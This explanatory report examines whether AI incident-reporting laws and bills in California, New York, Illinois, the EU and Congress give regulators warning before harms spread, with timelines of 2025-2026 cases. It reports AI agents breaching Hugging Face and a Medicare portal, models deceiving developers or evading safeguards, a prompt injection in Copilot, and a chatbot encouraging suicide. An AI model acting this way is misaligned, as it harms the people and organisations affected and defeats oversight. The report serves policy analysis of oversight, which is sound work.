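# Whether incident reporting lets regulators learn about AI harms before deployment scale

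## The problem of learning about harm before it is too late to act

Incident reporting means telling an authority about events in which a product or system caused harm or nearly did. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medicines have long relied on it. Laws in California, the European Union and elsewhere now require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report serious events too.

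These laws address a practical problem. A company trains a model, tests it, and offers it to several hundred million people, and some of its harms come to light only once people use it for things that no tester tried. A regulator who learns of such a harm within weeks can ask the company to correct the model. A year later, hospitals and banks may have built their own systems on top of the model, or strangers may hold copies that nobody can recall. Reports help with such harms only if they arrive while the harms are still easy to correct.

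It is well documented that tests miss some harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives two examples. Language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The first example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers found those errors by measuring them, so a better test than the standard ones could have caught them before release.

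### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, argued that avoiding a technology's unwanted effects requires knowing that it does or will do harm while it can still be changed. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018), and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, this is partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology as it spreads, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

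Many writers cite only the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw attention to the more practical part of Collingridge's work, on how to make mistakes easier to correct and less damaging. He used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be wrong. He called a technology insensitive to error when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and when the mistake makes little difference to the final pay-off. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure make a technology more sensitive to error, and he traced their effects in nuclear power, high-rise building, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

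By these criteria, a leading AI model resembles a nuclear reactor in some ways, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes specialised chips and data centres. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can alter it there, whereas a reactor operator has no equivalent way to alter a reactor. We therefore can't tell from the dilemma alone how soon control over AI becomes difficult. Genus and Stirling also recount critics' objection that the division into "early" and "late" is too crude, because a technology and the society around it go on shaping each other in between. Incident reporting belongs to that middle period, as a way of learning about harm after release but before the technology is entrenched, if there is enough time between the two.

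Bengio and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must decide about a new technology before there is strong evidence of its benefits or risks. If they act early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur in the meantime. Collingridge was concerned with how difficult and expensive it is to change something that people have come to depend on, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned with the harm that people suffer while officials wait. Good incident reports would ease the evidence dilemma by providing evidence sooner, but they would help with dependence on the model only by giving warning before it sets in.

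### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the most capable foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can power many different applications. The models that qualify change over time. The report's examples, from March 2025, included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Laws need a more stable definition and usually base it on the amount of computing power used in training.

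An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or caused far less than it might have. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the patient takes it and falls ill, that is an incident. It is a near miss if a pharmacist spots the mistake first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both, and distinguishes them from a hazard, the underlying flaw that makes such events possible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that most policy-oriented ones, including the EU's, cover only harm that has already happened. This matters for a regulator short of time because a near miss can reveal a flaw before it has hurt anyone.

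Incident reporting, called adverse event reporting in medicine and in the California report, can be mandatory or voluntary. Its purpose can be to learn how to prevent future harm or to hold someone responsible for harm that has already happened. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and observe that few systems achieve both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. Early warning depends on learning, but many of the legal powers behind reporting exist for accountability.

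Pre-deployment testing is any examination of a model by its developer or an outside evaluator before users get it. It includes standard evaluations, trials, and red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. After release, where the model runs matters most. A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or a partner, who can change or withdraw it there. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the developer cannot recall the copies people have made.

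### What counts as scale

The "scale" in catching a problem "before scale" can mean at least three different quantities, and each sets a different deadline.

The most familiar measure of deployment scale is the number of users. More users create more opportunities for harm, so the total harm grows with each week of delay. The technical work of correcting a hosted model does not have to grow with the number of users, because the provider can send the same fix to a billion people as to a thousand. But withdrawing a service altogether will anger more people if more people use it.

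The more deeply a model is integrated into other systems, the harder its deployment is to reverse. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. They also report that repairs after deployment disrupt users' operations. Integration can deepen even when the number of users does not grow. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that act without being prompted. By early December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), the company had extended them from its more expensive plans to the $20-a-month plan and switched them on by default for large corporate customers. With the user's permission, a dot can read email, sign in to websites and, once the user confirms,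 pay for purchases. A flaw can do more damage in a model that takes these actions than in one that only answers questions, and switching the agent off leaves its user with unfinished work.

Acting on a report also becomes harder as more copies of a model are outside the developer's control. With open-weight models, this happens abruptly when the developer publishes the weights, because users can then strip out safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. A report that arrives after that may still help people defend themselves or help the developer with its next model, but it comes too late to withdraw this one. The most useful warnings about open-weight models are therefore those that come from internal use or limited access before publication.

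### From event to intervention

For a regulator to address a harm that appears in use, five steps have to occur in sequence. The first is the event, in which the model causes harm or nearly does. The second is detection, in which somebody connects the harm with the model. The third is the report, which that person or company makes to an authority. The fourth is recognition of a pattern, in which the authority sees that separate reports have a common cause that will keep producing harm. The fifth is intervention, in which the authority, or the developer at its urging, changes something.

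The sequence can fail at any step. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation sees every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across developers, cloud providers and the firms that build products on a model. A detected event may still fall below the reporting threshold, the legal test that decides whether a developer must report it. The reporting rate is the share of actual harms that reach the authority as reports, and the reporting delay is the time between an event and when the authority learns of it.

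Even an unbroken sequence can be too slow. Call the time from event to detection *d*, from detection to report *r*, from first report to recognition *p*, and from recognition to a measure that takes effect *i*. Let *T* be the time from the first event until intervention becomes costly. Reporting works in time only if

*d* + *r* + *p* + *i* < *T*.

Because the delays add up, speeding up one step may achieve very little. A legal deadline for reports shortens *r* but not *d*, *p* or *i*. If nobody links the harm to the model, *d* never ends and the deadline has no effect. The delays also vary with the kind of event. A single catastrophic failure with an obvious cause can be recognized without a pattern of reports, so *p* is close to zero. Regulators may need a great many reports to distinguish a slight rise in a common harm, such as bad financial decisions, from ordinary misfortune. A near miss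 helps by starting the sequence before the first injury.

Growth in use affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose a flaw harms one in ten million users each week. It would harm ten people a week with 100 million users and 120 with 1.2 billion, so a pattern should show sooner in the larger population. But by then more people have been hurt, and probably more businesses depend on the model. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because waiting for scale improves the evidence but makes the problem harder to fix. Releasing a model in stages is one way to try to get some of the evidence while exposing fewer people.

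### How short the time can be

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is an example of how quickly use can grow. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the weekly user numbers that OpenAI has disclosed since 2023.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
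| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number doubled in the nine months to August 2024 and doubled again, from 400 million to 800 million, in the eight months to October 2025. Mediasat reports that OpenAI put it at more than 1.2 billion at a briefing on 2 December 2026, about the same as in the autumn. All these figures come from OpenAI.

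They also describe a product, ChatGPT, whose underlying models OpenAI has changed many times. This leaves less time to learn about a new model's harms before it reaches scale than the table suggests. The first model behind ChatGPT started with no users, but a new one can reach all of the product's existing users on the day of release. If scale means number of users, a hosted model may have no period of small-scale use unless its developer decides to create one.

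Leading models also lose first place quickly. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, its aggregate measure of model capability (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. Since then, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an account of Epoch AI's 2026 analysis. Some leads were far shorter. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists release dates of 31 March 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 April for OpenAI's o3. The seven-week median measures how fast the frontier moves, but it is only a rough guide to how long a model stays in use, because people may go on using a model long after a rival has passed it.

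If it takes two weeks to notice a harm, two to report it, eight to recognise a pattern and four to put a remedy in place, the delays in the inequality total sixteen weeks. These figures are invented but unremarkable. Had the first event occurred at the end of March 2025, the remedy would have arrived in the second half of July. ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in that time, and at the median pace the lead in capability would have changed hands twice.

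Quick replacement of models may help a regulator as well as hinder one. Reports about a superseded model may describe a flaw that no longer exists, in which case collecting them achieved little. But each new model is a chance to remove a known flaw before customers build on it, which is far easier than withdrawing a model already in use. How often old reports remain useful depends on how often new models share their predecessors' faults. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and so may share vulnerabilities. If that holds widely, a report about a superseded model is still worth reading, and may be worth sending to the developer's competitors too.

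## Which events the law requires developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same high threshold for reporting incidents to authorities. Except under one clause about deception, developers do not have to report anything until someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. The EU's threshold is lower, but it also generally requires harm. Members of Congress and an expert panel in California have proposed lower thresholds, some of which would cover near misses.

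### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It is therefore wrong to say, as some researchers still did in 2026, that only the EU mandates AI incident reporting. The Act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, lists four kinds:

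- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

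A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

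Under the clause on weights, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report anything until someone is injured, and by then there may be copies that nobody can retrieve. Reporting the theft itself would give a far more useful warning. The Act's whistleblower chapter includes property damage in its version of this clause, so the legislators had broader wording available.

Only the deception clause can cover a near miss, because the other clauses all require harm. It exempts tests built to find out whether a model will deceive its developer. On a plain reading, the exemption doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of programming skill, ordinary training or employees' use of the model. The clause leaves out a model that deceives only its user or another company, because the deception must be aimed at the developer. The behaviour must also be of a kind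 that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer will usually be the one to judge this because it holds the evidence.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not add to the events developers must report. The report need only include the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Act does not require developers to report the cause or how many people used the model, though officials would need the number of users to estimate how common the problem is.

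Members of the public can report through the same channel, but the office has to review only developers' reports. All developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. That list does not include other developers, who may need the warning if their models have the same flaw.

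The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under this provision if it doesn't.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to an early warning, because the state could learn about a model's risks before its release and without any incident. But three months is a long interval given how quickly new models overtake old ones.

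### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same four ways. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and are exempt from public records requests. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

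New York's deadline is much tighter than California's. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That leaves less room for delay than in California, where a company could spend weeks investigating before it accepts that it has "discovered" an incident.

If the federal government set a reporting rule at least as strict as the states' own, either state could let developers comply with that rule instead. New York would still require them to send the state copies of their federal reports. California's Act has no such condition, so its office could receive no reports from developers that chose to follow the federal rule.

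Illinois takes the same approach in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, as in California, the theft of model weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. Reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Act exempts specified information from the state's freedom of information law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027. But its core duties for large developers, including incident reporting, begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

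Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and any material departures from its own safety framework, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. An auditor might therefore find an event that the developer should have reported, but perhaps a year after the report was due.

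### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

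An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also counts as serious if it leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single death is enough, even if no one lost control of the model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, defines "undue delay" in days. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

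Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities. This duty can have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

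| Law | Events to report | Recipient | Start and time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury through weight theft or loss of control; catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026; 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027; 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
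| Illinois SB 315 | Substantially as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | From January 2028 | Civil penalty |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death; serious harm to health, property or environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | AI Office | Since August 2025; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
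| EU AI Act, Article 73 | As in Article 55, for high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028; 2 to 15 days | Set by national law |

### What the thresholds let through

Four invented events show how much these definitions leave out.

If a user dies by suicide after a chatbot has encouraged him for several months, California probably does not require the developer to report it. One death is far short of 50, nobody stole the weights, and the chatbot did not deceive its developer. A lawyer could argue that the company had lost control of the model, which SB 53 does not define, but a chatbot that answers its user's messages is doing roughly what the company built it to do. New York and Illinois would treat the case the same way. Under Article 55, the death counts even if the model contributed only indirectly, so the provider must report the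 death once it knows the model was involved. Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot were part of a high-risk system.

In the second case, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, breaks into another company's network and reads confidential files but injures nobody. Several real agents did something similar in 2026. California's clause on model weights covers access only to the developer's own model, so this break-in does not count, and the damage is well below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would have to report it only under the deception clause, which applies if the agent also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU, whether the developer must report the breach depends on its severity. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cyberattacks, but an intrusion that did little damage might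 not meet the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

Suppose a model in training finds a password, uses it without permission and tries to connect to an outside server, but a network fault blocks the connection. This is a near miss before any customer has used the model, and none of the laws clearly requires a report. The EU's definition covers only incidents that lead to harm. The three state laws would cover the event only if the model had also deceived its developer and met the other conditions of that clause.

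The last case is a new version of a chatbot that raises the share of users who withdraw from their friends from 2.0% to 2.1%. Among a billion users, that is a million more people. No law in the table requires a report, because there is no single incident and nobody can tell which users would have withdrawn anyway. A few cases might be severe enough to count as serious harm to health under EU law, but the provider could not identify them.

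The American thresholds mostly cover sudden, severe harm with an obvious cause. A regulator would probably hear about such an event without a reporting law, since a cyberattack that kills 50 people would be on the news long before the fifteenth day. The report may then explain what happened, but it will rarely be how the regulator first learns of the event. Officials are more likely to learn something new from reports required by the EU, because a single death linked to a chatbot may attract no public attention.

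### Attempts to lower the threshold

In August 2026, after its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second invented event fits that description almost exactly. But the passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting. Monitoring could shorten the time to detection, *d*, yet the state would learn nothing more unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

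In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from a four-person expert panel. The panel proposed wider incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel dealt only with catastrophic risk, so its proposals may not address the chatbot death or the rise in dependence. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting". Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but the 15-day rule stands until they pass one.

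The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. In the earlier example of a sixteen-week response, cutting the reporting time from two weeks to 48 hours would save only 12 days. No deadline helps with an event below the threshold, because nobody has to report it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's four categories but removes the injury requirement from two, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control. They would report confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Penalties could reach $1 million per day of violation and would apply to all frontier developers, not only large ones.

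The theft of weights would then be reportable straight away. An agent that broke into another company's network on its own initiative would probably count as a loss of control, but the bill does not define that phrase either. If a user had told the agent to break in, the developer could say that the model was under that user's control. It is also doubtful whether the near miss in training would count, because the model never got out.

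The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has a much lower threshold. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain model behaviours and capabilities, as well as harm. Developers would have to report a model's attempt to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system. They would also have to report the discovery that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

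Moran's bill would also require developers to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen but was avoided only for reasons unrelated to their own safeguards. The training run that a network fault interrupted fits this description. Developers would not have to report behaviour that appeared solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model was not in production and the behaviour did not indicate what it would do in deployment. That exemption is narrower than California's, and a result would not qualify for it merely because it came from a test.

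A third House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has an exemption for testing that could defeat its purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only for incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems offered to third parties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill therefore might well not have covered the event that prompted it.

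These reporting requirements are far from settled. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations. Its co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would instead let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed by 26 November.

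Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the party's AI legislation is still unclear. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

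### How broad a duty should be

A narrow reporting threshold misses precursors, but a broad one can produce so many reports that officials overlook them. Suppose a company's agents complete a billion tasks a month and one task in a million includes an attempt to get around a safeguard. If every attempt were reportable, the company would have to file a thousand reports a month, most of them about an agent that was blocked and gave up. Moran's bill allows penalties of up to $2 million a day, so a cautious lawyer would advise filing them all, and an official would have to find the few that mattered.

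Narrow and vague wording gives a company's lawyer reason to advise against reporting. To report under California's deception clause, a company has to state in writing that its model's behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is an awkward admission. SB 53 keeps the report out of public records but does not prevent the Attorney General from using it in court. Companies will have noticed that the Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week that the governor released the panel's recommendations.

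Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and no government could use its contents to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent or reduce a danger, and could still hold the developer liable on evidence obtained elsewhere. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, which suggests that this trade-off is reasonable if the aim is early warning. The drawback is that an agency that learns from a report that a company has been reckless would have to prove it from other evidence.

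Wei and Heim set out seven choices in designing a reporting system: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have materialised, how the authority enforces the duty, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. In SB 53, the requirement that a risk must already have materialised does more to keep useful warnings from the state than the reporting deadline, an enforcement detail on which public debate has concentrated.

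A reporting system can use different thresholds for different events. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. This combination fits the invented events fairly well. Mandatory reporting suits stolen weights and break-ins at other companies, which are probably rare enough that removing the injury requirement would add few reports. Voluntary reports could add detail about near misses that a company would otherwise keep to itself. The family of the man who died may know about his conversations with the chatbot before its developer does, so citizen reporting might reveal that case sooner.

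Minor attempts by agents to get round their safeguards are too common to report individually, but a count of them would still be informative. Developers could include this count, along with the number of tasks over which the attempts occurred, in the summaries of internal-use risk that they must already send to California. Regulators would then immediately notice a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, without reading a thousand separate forms. The slow growth in dependence also needs to be measured as a rate, because it is too gradual for any legal definition of an incident to cover.

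There is also a case for reporting before any incident. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), argue that developers hold much of the information others need about new risks, and should share what is critical to safety with government, industry and civil society. A developer may know that a model can find serious software flaws months before any outsider uses it. Moran's bill would require the developer to report such a discovery within a week.

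The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its release and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These reports would arrive early, but they would cover only what the developer had thought to test for.

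### How many reports the authorities have received

The laws give outsiders little chance to see how these thresholds work in practice. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent begins a year later. Neither report may include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. There are also so few frontier developers that even an anonymised description could identify the company. The reports may therefore contain little more than a total number of incidents.

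Legislators could not safely infer from a low number of reports that little had gone wrong, because their definition of a reportable incident leaves out some harmful events. For example, California could receive no reports in a year when agents broke into several companies, if none of the break-ins injured anyone or met the conditions of the deception clause.

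## Who notices a harm, and how long before a government knows

In some of the 2025 and 2026 cases, people took longer to notice a harm and connect it to an AI model than to report it. The first to notice included developers searching old records, a company under attack, and a moderator of a disused German website.

### What each party can see

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to reorder medicines, and the agent orders tablets of the wrong strength. The developer's records show a successful order. The clinic may notice weeks later that several patients are doing badly. A patient knows she is ill but may not know that software chose her tablets. Somebody has to combine these observations to trace the illness to the model, but nobody involved has an obvious reason to ask the others.

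*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need and sorts the causes of incidents into three types. System factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions, are present wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, makes decisions or acts on them, though the term does not imply that the agent has a mind.

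A regulator needs to know which type it is dealing with. If a flaw in training made the agent misread tablet strengths, every clinic that uses the model is at risk, but if this clinic's stock list was out of date, the others are probably safe.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers (the businesses that offer an agent to users) keep detailed records and give investigators the sensitive parts on request. Divided by who is likeliest to hold each kind of record, their list looks roughly like this:

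| Party | What it can see | What it would have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model received, its written reasoning and its actions | Complete activity logs with times and identifiers; the exact model version; a log of changes to each version; training methods and data |
| Business using the model | Results for its customers | Logs from the software around the model; which tools the agent had, what it did with them, and any errors |
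| User or injured person | The injury, and what the agent was supposed to do | The permissions and accounts given to the agent; account settings; other software on the device |

Without these records, outsiders can describe an event but not explain it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what could happen but omit the information that would show why the assistant complied, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was adequate. Even full logs don't always explain an event, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

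Developers also have to keep the records until somebody asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

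Officials who learn of an event late may first have to stop evidence from being deleted. About three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

### Seven cases with dates

In the table, "testing" includes training and other internal runs before release, and "deployment" means use by customers or the public. "Unclear" means that the public accounts don't establish the date.

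| Event | Developer aware | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a 16-year-old after long conversations with ChatGPT, April 2025 (deployment) | Unclear | Unclear; attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early September 2025 | August 2025, through his parents' lawsuit |
| Espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, 2025 (deployment) | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | 13 November 2025 |
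| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it, October 2025 (testing) | 25 May 2026 | Unclear | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April 2026 (testing) | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki, from 24 May 2026 (testing) | Possibly 21 June 2026 | Unclear | 4 September 2026, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 (testing) | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
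| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 (testing) | 20 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

The Medicare case has the fullest record, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health programme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the event by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September.

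Detection therefore took up to 54 days, and reporting took at least 29 more. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have sped up detection. OpenAI apparently had the relevant records throughout those 54 days but had not yet searched them. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began its wider review only after the Hugging Face breach.

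More time went by inside the government. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not pick it up for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September. The institute, arguably the body best placed to ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere, learned of the event 92 days after it occurred.

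The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public five days later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used an unacceptable channel. His own officials had also wanted some control over the timing. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. Officials would probably have acted faster on a more damaging intrusion once they knew about it, but nothing suggests that OpenAI would have found it sooner.

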